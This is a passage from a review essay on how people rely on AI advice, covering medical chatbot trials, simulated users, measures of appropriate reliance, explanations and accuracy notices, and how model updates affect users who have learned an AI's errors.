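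Newer chatbots can pass the same kind of test without showing that they can get missing information from a patient. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT, Gemini and the NHS's online symptom checker on ten complete written cases in September 2025. Of the 30 results, 27 recommended the right level of care, so the two chatbots were right at least 17 times out of 20. ChatGPT asked one follow-up question in all ten cases, and Gemini asked none. The NHS checker directed three emergencies to an ambulance from its opening page and asked between 8 and 22 questions about each of the others. Because each case was already complete, the chatbots had little need to ask questions, and the test could not show what they would do with a patient who mentioned only half the symptoms.

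### Why simulated patients did not predict them either

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers often have a second model play the user. Bean and colleagues tried this with their own scenarios. They instructed GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge and let it consult each of the three chatbots, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for human participants.

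The simulation also failed to show which scenarios people would find hard, so developers could not correct for its optimism by subtracting a fixed amount. When simulated users of GPT-4o scored 10 points higher on choosing the right action in one scenario than in another, real users scored only about 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated and real results were unrelated. The simulated patients were also too alike. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Presumably copies of one model describe an illness in much the same way, whereas real people differ in what they leave out.

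Training a user simulator on real conversations improves its predictions. Before training, the simulator that Chang and colleagues built made too few human mistakes and so greatly overestimated how well users would do. After training on part of the ChatBench data, its results on new questions correlated with those of real users at 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8b, up from about 0.4 for both. However, testing Llama-3.1-8b alone, with free replies, already gave a correlation of 0.61, so for that model the trained simulator was hardly better than having no simulated user.

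Simulated users are also poor substitutes for people outside medicine and exam questions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks in which a user asks an AI agent for help. The simulators were too cooperative and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Its simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks but too bad on the hardest ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a product tested only on simulations could fail these users without its developer noticing.

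Simulated users also reveal information too early, according to *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), whereas Bean's participants held it back. Testing a medical chatbot on such simulated users therefore hides the problem it most needs to solve, which is that people may leave out information it needs.

### Chatbots that ask questions

If users leave out symptoms because they do not know which ones matter, the chatbot could ask about them. Google has tested this on its own models in three studies with people who had real health questions.

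The largest such experiment is *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their symptoms to one of five chatbots, which the researchers assigned at random. All five ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and differed only in their instructions. One behaved like an ordinary chatbot and let the user lead. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these asked the standard questions that medical students learn, and two asked questions that the model chose. A list counted as correct if one of its first five entries matched the diagnosis that the participant later reported receiving from a healthcare provider.

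The interviewing chatbots were on average about 28% more accurate than the ordinary one. Those with standard questions were right 77.5% of the time and those that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The same model gave better answers because its instructions made it collect more information, which is strong evidence that the first loss is avoidable. But only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, some of those diagnoses may have been wrong, and allowing the chatbot five attempts is generous. The main limitation is that the researchers scored the chatbot's list and not what users concluded from it, so the study didn't measure the second loss.

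A chatbot's questions also help only if users notice them. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) developed a chatbot that asks for context, then improved it over several rounds of interviews. In one round, the chatbot placed its questions inside or after long answers, and only one participant in ten answered them directly. Another took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". The researchers then moved the answer into a separate column, so that only the questions remained in the conversation.

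In the final experiment, 130 people tried both this chatbot and plain Gemini 2.5 Flash on their own health questions. The new chatbot asked at least one question in 96% of its first replies, compared with 10% for plain Gemini. People with questions about symptoms had longer conversations with the new chatbot, about five turns instead of three. Participants overall found it more helpful and better suited to their situation, but they had no clear preference about which of the two they would use next time. The experiment did not measure whether anyone reached a more accurate conclusion.

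Users' satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring how well a conversation with a chatbot went. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations with 802 US adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some used a chatbot that led them through a series of steps, and others used a plain chatbot on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among those who answered a survey afterwards, 73.8% of people who used the structured chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain one. Clinicians who read a sample of the conversations also rated the structured ones as more thorough. But the clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with the participants' ratings, so people who felt well prepared had not necessarily had a better conversation.

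### Has the gap shrunk?

Part of the gap has probably closed, at least for chatbots that interview their users. None of Google's three studies compares a model's score on complete cases with what its users conclude, so they cannot show how much of the drop from 94.9% to under 34.5% remains. Newer models may well miss fewer conditions when a description is incomplete, but Bean and colleagues thought better models might just as easily widen the gap by raising only the score a model gets alone.

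The trial's participants were also imagining their illness. A real patient can feel where the pain is, can answer questions that a scenario doesn't cover, and has far more reason to get the decision right. But fear and pain could make the conversation worse. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the gap between what the chatbot can do alone and what people get from it would be larger or smaller for real patients.

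Some chatbot advice does influence real decisions. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a month-long field experiment in which patients had access to a chatbot before they saw a physician. The chatbot's advice leaned in particular directions, and patients' and physicians' decisions shifted the same way. Patients who bring a chatbot's suggestions to a physician pass on its mistakes as well as its knowledge, though the physician can catch those mistakes.

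Outside medicine, people using a model have sometimes done as well as the model alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people without specialist training answered difficult biology questions using either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and on many of the tests, people with access came close to the models' own scores or beat them. These novices could answer few of the questions without the models, so they had less reason to overrule a correct answer than someone who thinks they recognise a headache.

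*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) followed novices through several weeks of tasks in a real laboratory. Those with access to language models were no more likely to complete the main series of tasks than those without, but so few people in either group completed it that the trial could easily have missed a benefit. The group with access did need less time and fewer attempts on one of the tasks. Between the second and the eighth week, that group became less confident that the models were helpful, while the group without access became more confident. The paper suggests that novices may not recognise an incomplete or incorrect reply, or know what to ask next.

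## How can a study tell good reliance from bad?

Someone who accepts wrong advice from an AI may be unable to tell good advice from bad, or may catch most errors and have missed this one. To find out which, researchers have to record whether the AI was right in each case and whether the person followed its advice. Each case then has one of four outcomes: the person follows correct advice, follows wrong advice, overrides correct advice or overrides wrong advice.

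Some studies report only how often people agree with the AI, which shows very little about how well they use it. Suppose an AI judges 100 cases with two possible answers each and gets 80 right, and three people each follow its answer in 80 of the 100.

| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Overrides right advice | Overrides wrong advice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows exactly the right 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100% |
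| Follows a random 80 (on average) | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68% |
| Overrides only right advice | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60% |

All three agree with the AI 80% of the time, but their scores differ by up to 40 points.

Agreement can also be high because people and the AI reach the same answer independently. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, analysed four medical experiments in which 330 clinicians made more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians agreed with the AI in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's effect on the quality of their decisions varied widely and was largest for X-rays. With MRI scans, clinicians tended to stick to their first opinion, which limited what the AI could contribute.

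Accuracy is a better measure than agreement, but it does not show how people achieved it. Schoeffer et al. point out in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that two changes to an AI tool can raise accuracy equally while one increases reliance and the other reduces it. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and its users follow 80% of its right advice and override 30% of its wrong advice. Their accuracy is 67.5%. A new display that gets them to follow 90% of the right advice raises their accuracy to 75%, and so does one that gets them to override 60% of the wrong advice. But the first display raises their agreement with the AI from 77.5% to 85%, while the second lowers it to 70%.

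### Answering before seeing the advice

To find out what the advice changed, researchers can ask for an answer before showing it and again afterwards, although answering first may itself affect how people treat the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures based on these pairs of answers:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switches to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

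relative self-reliance = cases where the person keeps the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Someone who used advice perfectly would score 100% on both measures. Cases where the person's first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong are excluded, because they don't show which one the person trusts when the two conflict. Researchers who look only at final answers count a person as over-relying if they started with a wrong answer and then received the same wrong answer from the AI, even though the advice changed nothing.

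In the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, people kept their own right answer against wrong advice in 80% of cases, but switched from a wrong answer to right advice in 34%. The AI was right and the person wrong in about 21 of every 100 cases, and the person was right and the AI wrong in about 13. At those rates, people gain about 7 right answers per 100 cases from the advice, lose about 3, and miss another 14 that they could have gained.

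These measures have become common in research on reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Ten used relative AI reliance, and 20 had people answer before they saw the advice. Ten judged reliance only from the advice and the final answer. The review left out studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement or how often people changed their answers, so measurement in the wider field is probably worse. Twenty experiments tested laypeople or online workers, often on tasks in which they had no expertise or stake.

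The two measures need many cases to be precise. A participant who judges 16 cases with a 75% accurate AI receives only four wrong recommendations. If her initial answer is right on half of those, her relative self-reliance depends on two decisions. Researchers can pool participants to get a stable average, but they can say little about any one person.

Numerical answers cause another problem, because people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice, which is the distance the person moves divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. Someone who guesses 100, sees the AI's estimate of 200 and settles on 130 has a weight of advice of 0.3. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested ways to improve reliance on language models, reported its results on an estimation task using several cut-offs for what counts as reliance,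 including 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99. The person who settled on 130 would count as relying on the AI at the 0.01 cut-off but not at 0.5 or 0.99.

These measures suit chatbots even less well, because a reply can be partly right and the user can keep one part and rewrite another. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have barely begun to develop reliance measures for such output. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, the quality of the advice also depended on what the user had typed, so a user could get a poor result without misjudging anything the chatbot wrote.

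### Telling good advice from bad

A person may follow little wrong advice because she recognises it, or because she follows little advice of any kind. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, distinguishes these two cases. It assumes that each recommendation seems more or less convincing to the user, who follows those convincing enough to pass her threshold. Right advice is more convincing on average, but some wrong advice is convincing too. If she becomes more willing to follow the AI, her threshold drops and she accepts more right and wrong advice, without getting better at telling them apart.

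Let *H* be the share of right advice that she follows and *F* the share of wrong advice that she follows. Then

*d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

where *Z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). The first number, *d′*, measures how well she tells right advice from wrong, and is zero if she cannot do so at all. The second, *c*, measures her general willingness to follow. It is negative if she tends to accept advice and positive if she tends to reject it.

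Suppose one user follows 80% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, and a more sceptical user follows 50% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice. Both have a *d′* of 0.84, which means they are equally good at telling right advice from wrong. If each question has two possible answers and the AI is right 80% of the time, the first user scores 74% and the second 56%. If the AI is right half the time, both score 65%. The best threshold for following advice therefore depends on how accurate the AI is.

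By these formulas, the pooled rates in *Beyond AI advice* give a *d′* of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.6. People had limited ability to tell when the AI was right and they were wrong, and they were reluctant to change their minds.

Which of these problems matters more depends on the task. In one of the ten datasets, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so they would have done much better just by following it more. In another, people judging whether book reviews were positive or negative were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. They already followed it about as often as they should, and could improve much only by getting better at spotting its errors. In 37 of 41 comparisons, a model based on *d′*, *c* and each party's accuracy correctly predicted whether people would do better with AI advice or by judging independently and letting another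 person break ties. This is good evidence that these few measures capture most of what matters in such decisions.

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows why the distinction matters for design. Besides the AI's overall verdict, participants could see its separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, an explanation, or both. The table gives each outcome for all four groups as a percentage of all decisions.

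| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Overrode right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 50.8 | 14.1 | 24.2 | 10.9 |
| With separate verdicts | 54.1 | 15.9 | 20.9 | 9.1 |
| With an explanation | 53.9 | 15.0 | 21.1 | 10.0 |
| With both | 58.0 | 16.1 | 17.0 | 8.9 |

Between the plainest display and the fullest, *d′* hardly changed (0.31 to 0.38), while *c* fell from −0.31 to −0.56. Accuracy therefore rose mainly because participants were more willing to follow the AI. Across the experiment, participants introduced more than twice as many errors as they fixed when they overrode the AI. The accuracy equation implies that the same change in behaviour would have lowered accuracy if the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time.

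Showing the separate verdicts affected people mainly when the verdicts agreed. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether its two verdicts agreed or not, but participants still treated agreement as confirmation. When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, and cut the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. Both verdicts came from the same model, so they could easily share the same mistake.

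Each participant received only four wrong recommendations, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement in people's ability to spot errors. It also did not ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's recommendation, so the *d′* values above partly reflect how well they judged car prices. Someone who knows the right price will tend to reject wrong advice without assessing the AI.

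Researchers sometimes apply the same formulas to the task instead of the advice. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people decided whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. A "hit" meant finding a theme that was present, whether or not the AI had suggested it. The advice came from GPT-4 and was right 70% of the time. People who received recommendations were about as accurate as people without AI, and about as good at telling real themes from false ones, but they had a lower threshold: they needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation showed no clear shift in threshold. Participants who knew more about the subject were better at finding themes, but the recommendations shifted their threshold just as much. In a police investigation, this shift could mean more false accusations,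 even if the overall error rate stayed the same.

### What each kind of mistake costs

Two people can be equally reluctant to follow an AI, but that reluctance may harm one person's decisions much more than the other's. If a person and the AI are about equally likely to be right when they disagree, it hardly matters whose answer the person chooses. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore measure reliance by how much it harms decisions. They consider only cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and define the reliance level as the share of these cases in which the person goes with the AI.

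Suppose a person sorting 100 images into two categories would get 70 right without help, and an AI would get 75 right. They are both right on 55, both wrong on 10, and disagree on 35. Twenty of the disagreements are over sharp images, where the AI is right 16 times and the person 4. The other 15 are over blurred images, where the AI is right 4 times and the person 11.

The better of the two alone scores 75, which Guo and colleagues call the rational baseline. Someone who knew the pattern would follow the AI on sharp images and her own judgment on blurred ones, and score 55 + 16 + 11 = 82. This is the rational benchmark, the best score anyone could expect from the available information. Suppose the actual person follows the AI in only 10 of the 35 disagreements and scores 73. If she had chosen the best 10, all of them sharp images, she would have scored 76. So she loses 6 points (82 − 76)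 by following the AI too rarely, and 3 more (76 − 73) by following it on the wrong images.

Guo and colleagues call these the reliance loss and the discrimination loss. They divide both by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, 7 points here, so that researchers can compare experiments with different scoring. The split also suggests a remedy. This person would gain most from learning to follow the AI more often, but someone whose loss was mainly in discrimination would need help recognising when the AI fails.

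Guo and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments by separating how often people followed the AI from whether they followed it on the right questions, and this changed how they read the results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, a 2021 experiment by Bansal and others, explanations of the AI's advice did not improve people's answers to law-school admission questions. Bansal and others suspected that the explanations made people follow the AI too much. People did follow it slightly more than was ideal, but this had almost no effect on their scores. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their scores far more, so making them generally more sceptical would have achieved little. In the hotel-review experiment, the best possible combination of person and AI would have scored barely higher than the AI alone, so no interface could have produced much synergy.

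The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. The main calculation in these reanalyses treats the ideal decision-maker as if she already knew who was right in each case, which sets the standard too high and makes people look worse at discriminating than they are. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases, and reached the same conclusions.

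### Judging the outcome or the decision

Many researchers call it over-reliance whenever someone follows wrong advice, which judges people by the outcome. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and argues against it. Suppose two loan applications are identical, and the AI predicts that both borrowers will repay. One repays and the other defaults. By this standard, a loan officer who followed the AI both times relied on it well once and badly once, although she had no way to tell the applications apart.

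The paper favors strategy-graded reliance, which means following the AI when it is *expected* to do better than the person. Someone who is right 60% of the time and unsure of an answer should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even if the AI turns out to be wrong in this case. What to expect depends on what the person knows. If she knows only the AI's track record, her best strategy is to always follow whichever of them is usually better, which cannot produce synergy. If she also knows when the AI tends to fail, she can do better, as photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow.

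Guo and colleagues raise a related objection to counting outcomes. If people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to be following it too little. But researchers who count outcomes in such experiments often conclude that people follow it too much, because most of the loss comes from following wrong advice. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time on her own and can't tell when an AI that is right 90% of the time is wrong. If she always follows the AI, all her errors count as over-reliance, but overriding it more often would lower her score.

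Judging by outcomes has the advantage that researchers can observe them directly. To judge the decision, they have to estimate how often the person and the AI would each be right in similar cases, and decide what the person could have noticed. If they assume she could have noticed very little, they will excuse carelessness. They also have to decide whose expectations count, because a person who overrates her ability may expect to beat an AI that is better than she is.

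Outcomes are enough to measure results over many cases, and the accuracy equation uses nothing else. In a particular case, a bad outcome shows that someone judged badly only if there was something she could have noticed. If an experimenter plants an error that a careful person would spot, judging people by the outcome and judging them by what they could have noticed lead to the same conclusion.

Neither standard guarantees a good result. In another example from *In Search of Verifiability*, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right 10% of the time. Both can always tell when the AI is right, and they answer for themselves when it is wrong. Avery is 80% accurate alone and Blake 50%, so with the AI they reach 82% and 55%. They rely on the AI equally well, but their results are 27 points apart, so the paper recommends judging a human-AI team mainly by its overall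 performance.

### Trust ratings and proxy tasks

Asking people how much they trust an AI is much easier than measuring how they use it. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 included self-reported ratings, such as trust, confidence or usefulness, alongside measures of behaviour.

People's ratings of how much they rely on an AI predict their behaviour only moderately well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared these ratings with how often people followed the AI's recommendations and found a correlation of 0.43, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who based their decisions on the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less. A low rating may therefore come from someone who checks the AI's advice carefully, which designers often want.

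People can also prefer the design that leaves them worse at catching errors. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge from photographs whether fat made up more than a certain share of a meal's nutrients. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, gave recommendations with two kinds of explanation: a list of the main ingredients it had recognised, or four photographs of meals it had classed as similar. Sixty-five people used both kinds.

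These participants trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients than when it showed example photographs (3.68 versus 3.44 on a five-point scale), and 68% found the ingredient lists more helpful. They did about equally well with either when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the photographs and 48% with the ingredient lists. The AI once mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, a mistake that is easy to see when the example photographs show the wrong food.

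Researchers also use proxy tasks, in which people predict what the AI will decide rather than decide for themselves. These tasks test whether people understand the AI, but they also make people study explanations they might ignore in real use. Buçinca and colleagues gave 183 other people a proxy task with the same meals and told them the true fat content. This time people trusted the AI more with the photographs, and 62% said they would rather use that version. Their predictions were equally accurate with both kinds of explanation, even when the explanations contained errors, so the task did not indicate that one kind would help people catch wrong advice. Repeating both experiments produced the same main results.

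In a smaller study, 11 people thought aloud while making the real decisions. Eight preferred the photographs, as most people had in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made these participants pay more attention to the explanations than they normally would.

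## How do users' beliefs about the AI's errors affect the result?

A user can catch wrong advice because the answer looks wrong, or because she knows that the AI tends to fail on cases of that kind. The effect of knowing where an AI fails is hard to isolate, since people who know this usually know the task well too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues isolated it with a game in which players could not learn the task itself, only the AI's error boundary, which is the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong.

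### The assembly-line game

Objects pass along an assembly line, and the player decides whether each one is defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept it or press a "compute" button, which supplies the correct answer. The objects differ in features such as shape, size and colour, but the rule for what counts as defective is random, so studying an object does not help. Accepting right advice earns 4 cents, accepting wrong advice costs 16 cents, and computing earns nothing. The player sees the result after every round.

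If Marvin is right about an object with probability *p*, accepting its advice is worth on average

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents

Accepting Marvin's advice earns more on average than computing only when *p*, the chance that Marvin is right, is above 80%. Suppose Marvin is right about exactly 80% of objects. A player who accepts everything gains an average of 3.2 cents a round from right advice and loses 3.2 cents from wrong advice, so she earns no more than if she computed every time. A player who knows exactly which objects Marvin gets wrong can compute those and accept the rest, and this knowledge earns her an average of 3.2 cents a round.

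Bansal and colleagues hired 25 online workers for each version of the game. In the simplest versions, the AI, Marvin, failed on every object that fitted a pattern, such as small circles, and on nothing else. Players came closer to perfect play over the rounds. One player lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on small red circles. She then lost money on small blue circles and began overriding those too, but later made a mistake on another small red one. After that, she treated all small circles alike and played perfectly.

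Players earned less when Marvin failed on two patterns (for example, red squares and small circles) than when it failed on one. They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more patterns to consider. For a given number of features, they earned more when the pattern was more specific.

The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. When Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern, but never on other objects, players still improved with practice. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of the rest, they hardly improved, and only about half made the right decision. The payoffs help explain this, because Marvin was now right only 85% of the time outside the pattern, so accepting its advice there earned 1 cent on average instead of 4. Even a player who had worked out the pattern gained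 little by using it, and regularly lost 16 cents on objects that seemed safe.

Before analysing the results, Bansal and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude people who were not really trying. Some of those workers had probably tried and failed to find the pattern, so the results make learning look easier than it was. The results may also understate how much harder the complex patterns were to find, since more workers would have tried and failed on those.

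### When an update moves the errors

An update can leave Marvin's players worse off, just as it did the doctor whose new classifier made its errors on elderly patients. Suppose 20 of every 100 objects are small circles, and Marvin gets all of those wrong and everything else right, so it is 80% accurate. The developer then releases a version that is 85% accurate, which gets only 5 of the small circles wrong but also 10 of the other objects. The table shows what three players earn per 100 objects.

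| What the player does | Old version (80% accurate) | New version (85% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 cents | 100 cents |
| Overrides Marvin on small circles | 320 cents | 120 cents |
| Overrides Marvin exactly when it is wrong | 320 cents | 340 cents |

The update helps the player who knows nothing about Marvin's errors and slightly helps one who knows everything about them, but it costs the player who had learned the old error pattern 200 cents. After the update, she earns 280 cents by accepting 70 right recommendations and loses 160 cents by accepting 10 wrong ones, for a net of 120 cents.

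The user cannot recover the money by dropping her old habit of overriding the AI on small circles. The new version is right about 75% of them, and accepting its answers earns money only above 80%, so overriding is still her best choice. Her loss comes from the ten new errors, each of which turns a gain of 4 cents into a loss of 16. She can avoid these errors only if they also follow a pattern and she finds it.

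Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed that developers should check whether an update is compatible with what users have learned. They measure compatibility as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. In the example, it is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. They found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They then added a penalty to the training objective for errors on cases that the old model had got right. Developers can adjust the penalty to choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility. An update that corrected two of Marvin's errors on small circles and added none elsewhere would be only 82% accurate, but the experienced player would still earn her 320 cents.

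Keeping an updated model compatible with the old one can mean giving up some accuracy, and this helps only users who have learned the old model's errors. New users have not learned those errors, and users who accept every recommendation are better off with the more accurate version. Developers therefore need to know whether users have learned where the model fails before giving up accuracy for compatibility.

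### Training a model for the team result

In the game, Marvin's accuracy on small circles doesn't help a player who always overrides Marvin on them. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) asked whether developers could use this in training by letting a model become less accurate on cases that users will check anyway and more accurate on cases where they will accept its answer.

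They assumed a user who sees how confident the model is and accepts its answer if the confidence is at least

*a* − λ/(1 + β)

Here *a* is the user's own accuracy, λ is the number of points she loses for the effort of solving the case herself, and β is the number she loses for a wrong decision. A right decision earns 1 point. For a user who is always right, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 75%. Below it, she solves the case herself and the model's answer doesn't affect the outcome. The researchers trained models to maximise the pair's expected payoff instead of the usual measure of accuracy.

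The tests covered two types of model on six datasets. Four datasets were real, with two about credit, one about criminal reoffending and one about deaths in hospital. The expected payoff, which depends on how much probability the model gives to the correct answer, rose in 10 of the 12 combinations, but the model's accuracy usually fell. The points that the person and model together would have scored from right and wrong decisions fell in 9 combinations, including all 8 that used real data. For hospital deaths, the simpler model's expected payoff rose from 0.694 to 0.760, while its actual score fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

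On one of the credit datasets, the retrained model had low confidence in every prediction, so it left every case to the user. This improved the expected payoff, which is 0.5 for a user alone and was 0.487 for a user with the most accurate simple model. But the actual score with that simple model was 0.575, so retraining had replaced a useful model with one that gave no help.

The researchers simplified the datasets and searched exhaustively for the model with the highest actual score. On four of the six datasets, that model beat the conventionally trained one, mostly by small margins. The most accurate model is therefore not always the best adviser, but the training method did not reliably find the better one. All the users were simulated and perfectly rational.

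### Telling users where the AI fails

A developer who knows about a weakness but cannot yet fix it could tell users about it. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short notices such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". They recruited 225 people for three tasks. Two were the fake-review and bird tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues use to illustrate augmentation and synergy, and the third was classifying satellite images. For each task, 25 people worked without an AI, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers along with the notices.

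Each participant judged 30 items. The researchers set the AI's answers so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on 2 of 5 in one problem group and 1 of 5 in the other. For reviews, the problem groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. For birds, they were two similar kinds of wren and two similar kinds of woodpecker. The notices appeared only on items in the problem groups.

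With reviews and birds, people who had both the AI and the notices were significantly more accurate than people without an AI, while people who had only the AI were not. However, accuracy with the notices did not differ significantly from accuracy with the AI alone in either task, so these results are not clear evidence that the notices helped. With satellite images, people were already right about 90% of the time without an AI, and neither the AI alone nor the AI with notices changed their overall accuracy.

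The notices helped most with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people with no AI, because they accepted its mistakes about birds they could have told apart themselves. The notices removed this harm, and the group that saw them was the one that achieved synergy in the bird task.

With reviews, the notices did not improve accuracy on the problem groups. Participants became more accurate overall by following the AI more on the ordinary reviews, perhaps because they now knew where most of its errors were. But a review is either genuine or fake, so someone who learns that the AI is right about only 20% of a certain type can choose the opposite answer and be right 80% of the time. A participant who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answer in both problem groups would have got 26 of the 30 right, compared with 22 for the AI. The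 average participant did worse than the AI. A warning that the AI is probably wrong seems to help most people only if they can work out the right answer themselves.

Explaining how an AI works is a different kind of help, and it can backfire. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a cover letter with an AI assistant. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an outdated OpenAI model, and offered five suggestions at a time. The researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five. Half the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it produced its suggestions.

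People who knew more about the assistant wrote letters with more errors and accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. Rismani and colleagues had expected them to catch more mistakes. The researchers think understanding the assistant may have made people trust it too much. The evidence is thin, because the groups were small and an eight-person pilot had pointed the other way. The group that watched the longer video also included fewer native English speakers, although the researchers found no sign that this explained the result.

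The longer video could hardly have helped. It explained where suggestions came from, but the mistakes were planted in suggestions at random, so nobody could have predicted which ones to distrust, and the only way to catch the mistakes was to read every suggestion carefully.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Cabrera and colleagues told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 73% of the items they saw. They argue that this should not affect the comparison, because both groups with an AI received the same wrong figure. But it may have made the notices look more useful than they are. People without notices saw many more errors than they had been led to expect and may have begun to doubt the AI on every item, while people with notices could see that the errors were concentrated in certain kinds of items.

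People who are told an AI's accuracy do not simply replace that figure with the accuracy they observe. Cabrera and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Yin and others in which people agreed with an AI only slightly less often when its observed accuracy was lower.

Even a correct estimate of an AI's accuracy is hard to interpret. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) asked people who had made 40 predictions with an AI whether 80% accuracy was low, average or high for an AI doing that task. It also asked how much of their bonus they would give up to have its suggestions again. The bonus question is more informative because the value of a given accuracy depends on what mistakes cost. With Marvin's payoffs, accepting every suggestion is worthwhile only if the AI is more than 80% accurate. If a wrong acceptance cost only 4 cents, accepting every suggestion from an AI with 80% accuracy would earn an average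 of 2.4 cents a round.

### What people infer about language models

People use the same language model to correct grammar, plan trips and answer questions about photographs. They cannot test it on everything, so they predict how it will do on new questions from how it did on earlier ones. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) uses the term "human generalization function" for a person's belief that the model will answer one question correctly, given its answer to another. In one of the paper's examples, a model can answer questions about multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who has seen it succeed at the more advanced subject will probably trust it with the simpler one and get wrong answers.

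Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how far users' beliefs about an AI's errors carry over from one task to another. In the experiment, 240 people in the United States did three tasks with what appeared to be the same AI. Its answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and the order of the tasks varied. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

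For every 10 points higher that people estimated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they estimated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Some people may be optimistic about AI in every task, but that does not explain the whole effect. When the researchers left people's beliefs out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted people's estimates at the start of the next.

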